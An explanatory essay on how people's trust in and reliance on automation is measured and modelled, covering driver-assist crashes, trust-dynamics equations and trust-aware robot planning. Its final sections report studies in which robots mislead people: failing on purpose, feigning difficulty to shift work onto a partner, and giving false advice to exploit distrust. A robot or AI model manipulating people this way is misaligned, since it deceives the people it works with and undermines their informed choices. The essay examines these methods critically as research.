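Someone who gets advice from a machine every day has to decide each time whether to follow it. Researchers usually call this reliance appropriate when the person follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. By that standard, if a driver glanced away from the road 5,000 times and the car drove safely during all but one of those glances, the driver's reliance would be appropriate 4,999 times.

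Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this standard also leads to contradictions. People who use a program's advice often do better than they would alone but worse than the program would alone, which suggests they follow it too little. Yet researchers who examine individual decisions find that most of the loss comes from accepting bad advice, which suggests people follow it too much.

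Guo and colleagues instead judge a person's decisions by the payoff she could expect given the information she had. They define her reliance level as the share of cases in which she follows the machine. They count only cases where the machine's recommendation differs from her own judgment, because when the two agree, nobody can tell which one she followed.

For example, suppose that on 100 trips, a driver and her navigation system disagree about which of two routes is faster. Half the trips are on motorways and half are through towns. The system is right 90% of the time on motorways and 30% of the time in towns, and she is right the rest of the time. The table shows how often, on average, she would take the faster route under different strategies.

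| What she does | Trips on the faster route |
|---|---|
| Always follows her own judgement | 40 |
| Always follows the system | 60 |
| Follows the system on motorways only | 80 |
| Follows the system on 60 trips, chosen as well as possible | 76 |
| Follows the system on 40 motorway trips and 20 town trips | 64 |

Always following the better of the two sources gives her 60 good trips, and choosing between them as well as possible gives her 80. Guo and colleagues use this difference of 20 as their scale. If she follows the system 60 times instead of the ideal 50, she can have at most 76 good trips. Relying too often loses her 4 trips, or 20% of the scale, which they call reliance loss.

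She gets only 64 right, because she followed the system on some town trips and ignored it on some motorway trips. Her discrimination loss is therefore another 12 trips, or 60% of the scale. Persuading her to trust the system less in general might recover the 4 trips, but she would have to learn where it works well to recover the 12.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from a program about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations of the program's answers had made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people relied on it too much, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from people following the program on the wrong questions.

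In another experiment, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The program was so much better at this that always following it would have beaten their results in every condition. Even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the human judgements, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and the program together doing better than the program alone.

The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the program's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Making people think first may therefore bring how often they rely on a machine closer to the right level without helping them choose when to rely on it.

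These results may overstate discrimination loss. Nearly every case in the experiments was different, so the main estimate of perfect performance effectively assumed that a person could know which source would be right. Guo and colleagues say they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate, which grouped similar cases.

This distinction is useful for analysing the crash in Mountain View. The driver had Autopilot on for over three-quarters of his last trip, but the main problem may have been that he relied on it at an exit where he knew it had steered towards the barrier before. Researchers could not calculate his losses as Guo and colleagues do, because they would need to know his own judgement at each moment, and a driver looking at a phone may not have formed one.

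### Trust caused by trustworthiness

A person can have an accurate opinion of a machine for reasons unrelated to how well it works. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) calls trust warranted only if the machine's trustworthiness causes that trust. It defines trustworthiness as the ability to fulfil a particular "contract", something people expect the machine to do. Keeping to a lane and stopping for a crossing truck would be separate contracts, and a car could be trustworthy for one but not the other.

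Their example is a program with an attractive screen. A company with a large budget may produce both a good program and a good screen, so people who trust the program because of the screen will often be right. Their trust is still unwarranted, because they would trust the program just as much if the company made it worse and left the screen alone.

Jacovi and Miller propose an experiment to measure how much of people's trust in a system is warranted. Researchers measure the trust, make the system better or worse, and measure the trust again. The more the trust changes in response, the more of it is warranted.

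The AAA Foundation described Super Cruise differently to two groups. The system was the same but people's expectations of it differed, so the description must have caused part of their trust. Researchers at Georgia Tech instead varied how well a robot guided people. If following the robot showed trust, its earlier performance did not affect that trust enough to change anyone's choice in the main experiment. However, trusting a robot to find a room and trusting it to find an exit are separate contracts.

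Unwarranted trust becomes dangerous when a machine changes. An owner who trusts Tesla's FSD because of its name will trust the reduced edition on an older car as much as the latest version. Trust based on experience should adapt better, since a worse car fails more often, but a driver may need a very long time to notice. In the earlier example, looking away is wrong if the car fails in one of every 5,000 glances but right if it fails in one of every 20,000. Yet most drivers of either car would see no failure in 1,000 glances (82% in the worse car and 95% in the better one).

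Jacovi and Miller say that people who trust a system because of its results are trusting the method used to test it. That trust is warranted only if the test conditions match the conditions in which they will use the system.

People can also come to trust a system by understanding how it reaches its decisions, but only if they have some idea of what good reasoning looks like. An explanation of how a car's software identifies a stopped vehicle would not help a driver who cannot tell a sound method from a poor one.

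### Unknown and changing failure rates

The threshold is easy to calculate in an invented example because f is given. Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory between risk (the probabilities are known), ambiguity (they are unknown but could be discovered) and uncertainty (nobody can know them or even list everything that might happen). They argue that Guo and colleagues' method works only for a settled decision problem, with known goals and outcomes.

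A driver is mostly facing ambiguity, because she knows roughly what could go wrong but not how often the car fails.

Even so, she can use the threshold to work out how much evidence she would need. If a car failed at exactly the threshold rate of 1 in 10,001, about 5% of drivers would still see no failures in 30,000 glances. At 20 glances a day, collecting that much evidence would take her more than four years, and a software update could make it out of date. Until she has that evidence, she has good reason to keep watching the road.

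Failure rates also vary with conditions, so an average can be dangerously misleading. Suppose a car fails in one of every 50,000 glances in good light but one of every 500 in low sun, and only 1% of glances happen in low sun. The average rate is about 1 in 25,000, which is below the threshold. But in low sun the car fails 20 times as often as the threshold allows. A driver who knows this can adjust, provided she realises when the car is working poorly. In the FSD crashes that NHTSA reviewed, drivers got little or no warning that the cameras' view was poor.

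### Harm to other people

Coleman's banker risked his own bank's money, but a driver who looks away also risks the lives of people outside the car. At Key Largo and in both BlueCruise crashes, the drivers who had been using the automation survived and other people died.

Wagner and colleagues say that people judge risk as they perceive it and "from an egocentric perspective". Suppose that only 2,000 of the 10,000 units lost in a crash fall on the driver. If she counts only her own loss, the threshold failure rate is 1 in 2,001. If the true rate is 1 in 5,000, each glance away gains her about 0.6 units on average but causes a net loss of about one unit when everyone is counted. She may therefore overrely on the car even if she knows its failure rate exactly. Better information about the car would not change her choice, but a lockout or the prospect of paying damages might.

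L should therefore include everyone's losses. But the total does not settle whether the driver may impose the risk on others, since a person standing beside a parked car gains nothing when the driver reads a message and has not agreed to the risk. Ignoring the driver's benefit would reduce the threshold to zero, and that standard, if applied generally, would also rule out ordinary driving, because it endangers bystanders too. The formula can show that a glance is too dangerous even when the driver's convenience counts in full, but it cannot show that a glance is fair to the people it endangers.

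### People who do not calculate

The threshold is a standard for judging drivers' choices, so it can be correct even though drivers do not work out expected values before they look at a phone. It is much less useful for predicting what they will do.

Wagner and colleagues try to account for this by comparing the risk with each person's aversion to risk at that moment. They calculate the risk as the probability of failure times the difference between the good and bad outcomes. For the driver, that is 10,001 divided by 5,000, or about 2 units. The reliance threshold is the special case in which a person accepts only risks smaller than the benefit, which here is 1 unit. A driver who tolerates a risk of 3 units will look away. The comparison may describe her behavior accurately, but it does not show that looking away is a good choice.

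Their predictions were also sometimes wrong. They expected people in the maze with a one-dollar bonus to stop following a robot that guided them badly, but most continued. Some who did not trust the robot said it was better than no guidance. These people may have been right, because b and L depend on what a person would do without the machine, and someone who is already lost risks little by following a poor guide.

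A driver can also avoid calculating at every glance by adopting a rule before she sets off, such as leaving her phone in her bag. Benk and Sokol list rules, routines and delegating to someone else among the strategies for simplifying later decisions. Carmakers could estimate f from thousands of cars and use it to decide how long a driver may look away before the car warns her. To do so, they would need to know when their cars crash, but they may not hear of every crash directly. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an internet forum.

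## Models of how trust changes with experience

Few drivers know how often their car would fail if they looked away, so they have to form an expectation from their own trips and revise it when something goes wrong. Several researchers have written equations for this process that predict how far trust will fall after a particular failure. Researchers can compare these predictions with the trust people report.

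### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published one of the earliest equations for how trust changes with experience in 1992. Their participants operated a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice and could leave parts of the work to automatic controllers. In some trials, a fault made the plant deviate from the operator's settings. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023, *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*).

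Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reprint it with its coefficients, which multiply out to:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t − 1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t − 1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t − 1) + a(t)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T(t) | Trust after the current trial, t |
| 0.570 T(t − 1) | Trust carried over from the previous trial |
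| −0.740 F(t) | Loss from a fault in the current trial. F is 0 for no fault and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35% |
| +0.296 F(t − 1) | Partial recovery from a fault in the previous trial |
| +0.062 P(t) | Gain from the plant's performance in the current trial, as a percentage |
| −0.013 P(t − 1) | Small correction for performance in the previous trial |
| a(t) | Random variation that the other terms do not explain |

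If performance holds at 80% with no faults, trust settles at about 9.1. If a fault of size 4 then occurs in one trial and performance drops to 60%, trust falls to 4.9. Once the plant works normally again, trust rises to 8.2 after the next trial, then to 8.6 and 8.8. If the fault and poor performance continued instead, trust would sink to 2.7. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, likewise found that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

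Because F and P are separate terms, a fault of size 4 lowers trust by almost three points even if performance does not drop. A driver might likewise lose trust in a car that swerves and recovers without hitting anything.

The equation includes faults and performance from only one trial back. Lee and Moray's software tested longer histories, but Moray told Raeth and Reising that the longer histories did not fit the ratings better. Older trials still have some influence through T(t − 1), but that influence shrinks by 43% with every trial.

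Adding up weighted terms can also produce trust values above the top of the scale. With no faults and performance at 100%, trust settles at 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray neither explained nor tested why trust should be a weighted sum. They add that the equation may apply only to the original experiment, because it needs that experiment's measures of faults and performance. Drivers, for example, don't receive a performance score for their car after each trip.

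Raeth and Reising wanted to use the equation in fighter cockpits, so they gave it a longer memory and a term for danger. They tried it on an imaginary three-hour attack mission in which a decision aid failed twice. Predicted trust fell to 45% of its maximum for an experienced pilot and 42% for an inexperienced one. No pilots took part, so these figures follow only from the model's assumptions.

In their version, danger limits how far trust can recover. They took the idea partly from Victor Riley, who found that people may rely less on unreliable automation when its errors would have worse consequences. But this finding is about reliance rather than trust, and danger lowers the reliance threshold, so it can change how much trust a pilot needs without changing the trust itself.

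### From trust to the decision to rely

In Lee's later experiments with the pasteurisation plant, a time-series model predicted how much operators used the three automatic controllers from their trust in the controllers, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases. It explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance. Operators also checked the automation more often when they did not trust it, which fits the account of complacency in which people monitor automation less as they come to trust it more.

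Reliance can also lag behind trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review a model in which an operator's preference for automation over manual control moves only part of the way towards its new value at each step. Suppose the preference is 0.8, where anything above zero means using the automation. A failure then leaves the operator with slightly less trust in the automation than confidence in herself, which makes the new value −0.2. If the preference closes 30% of the gap at each step, it goes to 0.50, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.04 before falling below zero at the fifth step, so she keeps using the automation until then despite trusting it less than herself.

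### Trust as a tally of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020) replaced the sum with a running tally in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. They describe a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value is. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. The predicted trust is the mean, α/(α + β), and the curve narrows as the two numbers grow.

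The model adds a weight wˢ to α after a success and a weight wᶠ to β after a failure. These two weights and the starting values of α and β describe how one person's trust will respond to any sequence of successes and failures.

In an invented example, a driver starts at (4, 2), so her trust is 0.67. Ten successes of weight 1 take her to (14, 2) and raise her trust to 0.875. One failure of weight 3 then takes her to (14, 5) and lowers it to 0.74. She would need 21 more successes to get back to 0.875.

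The same failure on her first trip would have lowered her trust much more, from 0.67 to 0.44. After 1,000 successes, it would lower her trust only from 0.998 to 0.995. This matches a common finding that trust becomes more stable as people gain experience with a machine. But in the model, a driver with a long record of good trips is also very slow to notice a change. If a software update made her car fail on every trip from then on, her trust would fall below 0.9 only after 37 failures. A real driver would surely lose faith sooner. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant, and suggest further research on machines that change. One remedy would be to shrink both numbers a little after every trip, so that old evidence gradually lost its influence.

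If a machine succeeds a proportion r of the time, trust eventually settles at

r wˢ / (r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ)

If the weights are equal, this value is r, so a person who treats the trust scale as the probability of success ends up with calibrated trust. With the weights in the example, trust in a machine that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75. A person who gives failures extra weight should therefore end up undertrusting the machine, and lasting overtrust looks impossible.

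This calculation holds only if she sees every failure. Suppose she notices only one failure in five and counts the others as successes. Her trust then settles at 0.94, above the true 0.9. A driver who has stopped watching the road will miss many small errors that the car corrects or that other drivers compensate for, and each missed error will add to her trust. Guo and Yang's model leaves out this effect because they assume that people learn the result of each task immediately.

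### The drone experiment

Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from an earlier experiment. The 39 participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick and searched the drones' images for threats, but could see only one task at a time. An automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable alerted them when it found a threat. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, in a session of about an hour.

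To predict one person's trust, Guo and Yang first learned from the other 38 people how the four numbers usually vary from person to person. They then used the person's ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. The root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. But Guo and Yang had modified both of those models to use only the robot's performance history, so OPTIMo lacked the behavioural data from which it normally infers trust.

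Some of the accuracy comes from asking people to rate their trust. The error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. It would be useful to also test a rule that repeats each person's last rating, which might do nearly as well if trust barely moves between ratings.

Guo and Yang found three types of people. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust much as the model predicts, "oscillators" had trust that went up and down far more, and "disbelievers" reported low trust almost throughout. Four people almost always gave very low ratings, however well the drones did. The types are a helpful description, but Guo and Yang sorted people partly by how badly the model predicted their ratings. The Bayesian decision makers were therefore grouped together partly because the model fit them, so the existence of this group is not separate evidence that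 people update their trust as the model describes.

### OPTIMo and hidden trust

Stopping people to ask them to rate their trust is impractical when they are busy, such as when they are driving. OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, estimates trust mainly from what happens while a person supervises a robot. For example, the supervisor lets a drone follow a boundary on the ground and takes over control when it needs help. Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek presented OPTIMo in 2015, and it forms part of the framework in Xu (2016), *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*.

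OPTIMo represents trust as a hidden state and assigns a probability to each possible level. It updates these probabilities using the robot's recent performance and the supervisor's takeovers, reports of gained or lost trust, and occasional trust ratings. Xu and Dudek trained a separate copy of the model for each person because supervisors may differ in how soon they take over when the robot starts to make mistakes.

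As a simplified example, suppose trust has only two levels, high and low, which are equally likely at first. Suppose also that this supervisor takes over in 10% of moments when her trust is high and 40% when it is low. If she takes over now, the probability that her trust is high falls from 50% to 20%. She then rates her trust as high. If she gives that rating 90% of the time when her trust is high and 20% of the time when it is low, the probability rises to 53%, close to the initial 50%.

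Xu and Dudek tested OPTIMo on data from an experiment with roboticists. Xu reports that it predicted trust more accurately than several existing techniques and could update its estimate in real time. The 0.139 from the drone experiment does not contradict this, because it was measured without the interventions OPTIMo was designed to use. Roboticists' trust may also be unusually easy to predict, since they know what a robot's mistakes look like and when to step in.

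Interventions are still uncertain evidence of trust. A supervisor may take over because she enjoys steering, or fail to take over because she is looking elsewhere. If a driver fell asleep, a model trained only on alert drivers could incorrectly infer trust from the lack of interventions. The model would also need an estimate of whether the driver was awake and watching, perhaps from a camera.

### Whether failures count for more than successes

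Many researchers hold that trust is slow to build and quick to lose, and experiments with people give this some support. In the drone data, Guo and Yang found that wᶠ was greater than wˢ for most participants. Ratings also fell sharply after a failure in the construction tasks that Naderi and colleagues ran with a four-legged robot.

A sharp fall in trust after a failure does not by itself show that people give failures extra weight, because people who start with high trust lose more from a failure than they gain from a success even when they weigh both equally. For someone at (9, 1), with trust of 0.9 and a weight of 1 for each outcome, a success raises trust by 0.009 and a failure lowers it by 0.082, nine times as much. The success changes her trust less because she already expected it.

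When trust is low, a success can change it more than a failure does, even if the failure has more weight. At (1, 9), a success of weight 1 raises trust from 0.10 to 0.18, while a failure of weight 3 lowers it only to 0.08. Any single ratio of trust lost to trust gained is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much people trusted the machine beforehand.

In Lee and Moray's equation, which was also fitted to people's ratings, a ten-point rise in performance adds exactly as much trust as a ten-point fall removes, and most of the trust lost after a brief fault returns in the next trial. The operators in their study could see the plant working again, but a driver whose car has just missed a lorry may not get such clear evidence that the fault has gone.

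Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, puts the ratio at about 1.5, citing a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. But Kalluri gives the number of studies in that meta-analysis as 69 in one place and 142 in another, so the ratio needs checking against the original.

Kalluri then built the ratio into a computer simulation of human-robot teams, with no human participants. Each failure had 1.5 times the effect of a success, but over a whole run the simulated people gained more trust than they lost. The table compares the ratio of total trust lost to total trust gained with a simple calculation of what that ratio would be if trust changed only when the robot succeeded or failed.

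| Robot's reliability | Loss ÷ gain in the simulation | Loss ÷ gain from successes and failures alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.53 | 3.50 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.17 |

With a robot that is right 90% of the time, the two columns are nearly the same because failures are too rare for their extra weight to matter much. Kalluri gives this explanation, and it should hold for people as well. With a robot that is usually wrong, the simulated people should have lost far more trust than they gained, but they did not, probably because the model also lets communication and transparency restore trust. The results for unreliable robots therefore depend heavily on how strong Kalluri made those effects, and only an experiment with people could show whether that strength is realistic.

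### Following a robot after seeing it fail

In the staged fire at Georgia Tech, all 13 people who had just seen the robot get lost still followed it. The Beta model can reproduce this too easily, because several different assumptions fit the result. A volunteer who began at (4, 2) would have had trust of 0.44 after one failure of weight 3. That would be enough to follow the robot if the benefit of a good exit seemed twice as large as the harm of a bad one, because the reliance threshold would then be 0.33. The model could also fit if the volunteers began with much firmer trust, or if they did not think the detour was a failure.

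Data on whether people followed the robot cannot alone show which of these is right. Most people in the virtual office abandoned the robot after a detour, so at least one of the model's numbers must have been different in the real building, and the model does not explain why. Researchers would have to ask volunteers how much they trusted the robot before the detour, after it and during the alarm, and whether they had noticed anything wrong. They would also have to add a rule to the model for how trust determines whether a person follows the robot.

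Lee and Moray's equation is harder to apply because it has no value of F for a robot that enters the wrong room. OPTIMo would probably count following the robot as a sign of trust in it, but the volunteers may have followed because they trusted the university or felt obliged to. Separating these motives would require adding them to the model as hidden states and having evidence that bears on one and not another, such as whether people also follow a printed arrow.

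### Transfer of trust between tasks

Guo and Yang give each person a single trust value for the drones, so their model cannot show how much a robot's failure to find a room affects trust in its ability to find an exit.

Some robot designers already rely on trust transferring from one task to another. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot clearing a table chooses its actions using an estimate of a person's trust. It moves plastic bottles first and moves a wine glass only when the estimate is high enough, which works only if the trust it gains by moving bottles extends to the glass.

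Trust probably does not transfer equally in both directions. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite evidence that people lose more trust in automation when it fails at an easy task than at a difficult one. A machine that fails at an easy task is unlikely to manage a hard one, but success at an easy task is only weak evidence that it can do harder ones.

The Beta model could handle this with a separate pair of numbers for each task and a share that sets how much an outcome in one task counts towards trust in another. Suppose trust in the robot's knowledge of exits starts at (4, 2), or 0.67, and the robot then fails to find a room, a failure of weight 3. If a third of that weight carries over, trust in its knowledge of exits falls to 0.57. If all of it carries over, trust falls to 0.44. Researchers would have to measure these shares by letting people see a machine fail at one task and asking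 how much they trust it with the others. Ten tasks would require 90 shares, one for each direction between each pair, so a practical model would need some rule based on how similar or difficult the tasks are.

Even for one task, a single trust score can combine ratings that recover by different amounts. Naderi and colleagues looked at individual questions and found that the trust restored by the robot's apology came mostly from how people rated its interaction and communication. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly. Competence should matter more to someone deciding whether to give the robot another job, but the overall score mixes the two.

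### Trust before the first use

People trust or distrust machines before they have used them. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish this dispositional trust, which comes from personality, beliefs and prior knowledge, from trust learned by experience. The starting values of α and β in the Beta model can represent dispositional trust. In the drone experiment, α started larger than β on average, so most people began with a favourable view.

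The starting values also show how firm that view is. One driver might begin at (4, 1) and another at (80, 20). Both have trust of 0.8 and would give the same answer on a questionnaire. After one failure of weight 3, the first driver's trust falls to 0.50 and the second's only to 0.78. If an advertisement makes drivers' trust firmer as well as higher, a survey of new owners would detect only the higher trust.

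In Lee and Moray's equation, the effect of starting trust fades quickly. Only 6% of any difference remains after five trials, and less than 1% after ten. Yet the drivers the AAA Foundation taught about "AutonoDrive" still differed in many of their beliefs from those it taught about "DriveAssist" after 31 miles in the same car. This result does not refute the equation, because it isn't clear how many trials a 31-mile drive amounts to, but it fits better with starting trust that is slow to change.

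In Kalluri's simulation, the groups' final order of trust followed their starting values, even after some 33 hours of simulated work. The group that ended with the most trust, 73 out of 100, had started at 70 and worked with a robot of only 40% reliability. The group that ended with the least, 38, had started at 20 and worked with a robot of 90% reliability. All three groups that started at 50 finished between 58 and 63. Kalluri treats the first group's result as a warning about overtrust, but that group's trust was already high at the start.

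None of these models predicts a person's starting level of trust from what they have heard about the machine. Guo and Yang estimate it from ratings people give after they start using the machine. To predict it for new drivers, researchers could ask people to rate their trust after reading an advertisement or a manual but before driving, then show them all the same failure in a simulator and ask again. The first rating would measure their initial trust, and the size of the drop would help show how firm it was.

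## Machines that estimate and adjust a person's trust

The Beta model and OPTIMo predict how much a person trusts a machine. A robot can also use such a prediction to plan its actions, as the table-clearing robot does when it moves bottles before a wine glass. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Min Chen, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues, describes how to plan this way using a model called the trust-POMDP.

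### The parts of the trust-POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. In Chen's task, a person and a robot arm clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or takes the object herself.

| Part of the model | In the table-clearing task |
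|---|---|
| Visible state | The objects still on the table |
| Hidden state | The person's trust, from 1 to 7 |
| Robot's actions | Reaching for one of the remaining objects |
| Observation | Whether the person lets the robot continue |
| Change in trust | Up after a success, down after a failure, level or slightly down after she steps in |
| Reward | Points for the team, depending on the object and the outcome |
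| Belief | A probability for each level of trust, which the robot updates after each observation |

The team gets no points for an object the person takes herself. The next table gives the points for the other outcomes, and the chance that she lets the robot continue if she thinks it will succeed 50% or 90% of the time.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Lets it continue (50%) | Lets it continue (90%) |
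|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 62% | 71% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 27% | 80% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 5% | 86% |

These chances come from the model's formula, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the number of points she expects if she lets the robot continue. For the glass at 50%, v is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 9 = −3. She is more likely than not to let the robot continue when she estimates its failure rate at below one in four, which is also the reliance threshold for these points. The formula is less convincing for the bottles, where she can lose nothing. It predicts that she will often step in anyway, because it puts the chance of either choice close to one half when few points are at stake.

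Her choices also reveal her trust. Suppose the robot considers her equally likely to be trusting or doubtful. A trusting person expects it to succeed 90% of the time, and a doubtful one expects 50%. If the robot reaches for the can and she lets it continue, the probability that she is trusting rises to 75%. If she takes the can, the probability falls to 21%. If the robot reached for a bottle instead and she let it continue, the probability would rise only to 53%, because both kinds of person would probably let it continue. When the robot plans, it has to weigh the points from each action against what the action would reveal about her trust and how it would change that trust.

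Chen and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each object. Including trust only slightly improved predictions of their choices. It raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from −156.40 to −153.37, but added at least three parameters. The Akaike criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, cancels almost all of that gain.

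Other researchers have since used the same structure for robots that plan their own routes. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), the robot encounters incidents along its route and estimates the person's trust from whether they take over.

### The table-clearing experiments

Chen and colleagues compared their trust-POMDP robot with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. They ran one experiment online, where 201 people made their choices while watching videos, and another in which 20 people worked with a real robot arm.

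| Reduction in interventions with the trust-POMDP robot | Online | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Can | 54% | 100% |
| Glass | 31% | 71% |

Teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly more points in both experiments. Average trust developed similarly with each robot, so the advantage probably came from when the robot reached for the glass.

The robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention was a mistake, and any method of raising trust would have helped. The experiments therefore could not show whether the robot would avoid raising trust too far. They also did not include a robot that always took the bottles first without estimating trust. Such a robot might have done just as well, since the easiest order was also the best one.

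### Why maximising trust can cost points

The two goals call for different plans when the robot is likely to fail. Chen and colleagues calculated what the robot should do if it dropped the glass 90% of the time. The team would lose 7.8 points on average if the person let it try, so she should step in. The robot's best plan was to reach for the glass first, before any successes had made her more willing to let it continue.

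They then cut the value of each bottle from 1 point to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. The best plan now began with the can, to test her trust. If she took the can, the robot did not need to lower her trust. If she let the robot continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that she would be more likely to take the glass.

At the reduced bottle value, failing with three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that she leaves the glass to the robot by about 12 percentage points. At the original value, it would have to lower that chance by 38 percentage points.

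Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. The difference is statistically significant, but almost any difference would be with enough simulated runs. This one is small, about 6% of the standard deviation between runs, calculated from the reported test. The simulation still shows that the most trusted robot is not always the most useful one. The paper's abstract mentions intentional failure among the results of its "studies", but Chen's team tried the plan only in simulation, so nobody knows how people would react to it.

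### Whether deliberate failure is manipulation

The simulated robot and person have the same goal, and the robot's failures with the bottles make her expectations about the glass more accurate. But the failures are false evidence, since the robot could have moved the bottles. They also work only if she generalises from bottles to glasses, and then she ends up undertrusting the robot with bottles. Someone whose trust has functional specificity would conclude that the robot drops bottles and might still let it take the glass.

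Chen's team chose this method partly because their robot arm cannot talk. A printed message saying that the arm usually drops glasses would protect the glass without misleading anyone or wasting three bottles. The model assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. If they learned that it sometimes fails on purpose, they could no longer tell what a failure meant.

Misleading someone is harder to defend when the machine's goals differ from hers. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, describe a person and a robot setting a table. Both want more plates on it, but each would rather the other carried them. If the person knows that carrying is easy for the robot, it brings two plates on each of two turns, and she brings none. If she doesn't know, the robot can bring one plate and then stop. She concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two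 herself.

The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8 and hers falls from 4 to 2, while the table ends up with three plates instead of four. The robot's plan follows from its goal and a model in which she takes its actions at face value, although nobody programmed it to deceive her. A person who allowed for deception, and already thought that carrying was probably easy for the robot, would not be fooled. Losey and Sadigh see a good use for such influence in assistive robots, where it could keep users from depending on them too much, but a company could use the same method to make people do more of the work.

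A robot can also have an incentive to keep trust low. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scans 15 sites and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. If distrustful people in the robot's model do the opposite of what it advises, the robot can get the intended result by giving wrong advice. This lowers trust further, so people do the opposite more reliably. The incentive disappears if distrustful people in the model ignore the robot and use their own judgement.

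Guo's team tried to correct the behaviour by giving the robot a bonus for gaining trust and shrinking that bonus as the mission went on. The table shows average results for an accurate robot when trust starts at 0.33. Scores are negative because they count injuries and lost time.

| Robot's assumption about distrustful people | What they actually do | Score without bonus | Score with bonus | Final trust without bonus | Final trust with bonus |
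|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | Do the opposite | −768 | −833 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Do the opposite | Use their own judgement | −809 | −763 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Use their own judgement | Use their own judgement | −711 | −713 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

When the robot's assumption about human behaviour is right, the bonus makes the team's score about 8% worse. When people use their own judgement instead, the bonus improves the score by 46 points, so it partly protects the team if the assumption is wrong. That protection is valuable because the paper gives little support for the assumption. It cites reverse psychology between people, and its own results involve no human participants. Even with the bonus, the robot gave manipulative advice at the last site, where there were no later rounds in which it could benefit from trust.

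Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, limit how much task reward the robot will give up for the correction. They assign each state of trust a value, Φ, and give the robot an extra reward of γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) after each round, where γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards. When these extra rewards are added up over N rounds with the same discounting, the intermediate values cancel, leaving γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). The first state is the same whatever the robot does, so the designer can limit the loss of task reward by limiting how much Φ can vary between possible final states.

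In a simulation of the same mission, the robot estimated a 6% chance of danger at the first site, so the honest advice was not to wear the gear. With a limit of zero, the robot advised wearing it once trust fell below about one half. With a limit of 30 points, it gave honest advice over a wider range of trust levels, and with a limit of 300 points, it did so in most cases. For comparison, the penalty for wearing the gear at one safe site is 44 points higher than for going without it.

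The limit protects the team's score, and the robot will still give false advice whenever honest advice would lower that score too much. Designers could instead prevent the robot from giving false advice and accept any resulting loss in score. Another weakness is that trust in the simulation rises only when the robot's advice turns out to be right. Real people can also trust a robot because of an empty claim, as they did when Nayyar's evacuation robot said it knew the closest exit. A bonus for trust could therefore reward a robot for making such claims.

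### Control of transparency

A machine can influence a person's trust by changing how much information it shows, without failing or giving false advice. In *Human Trust-Based Feedback Control* (2020), Akash and colleagues built a decision aid for people searching buildings for danger. The aid varies its transparency, which is the amount of information it gives with each recommendation. Its POMDP treats the person's trust and workload as hidden, and estimates them from whether she follows the recommendation and how long she takes to respond.

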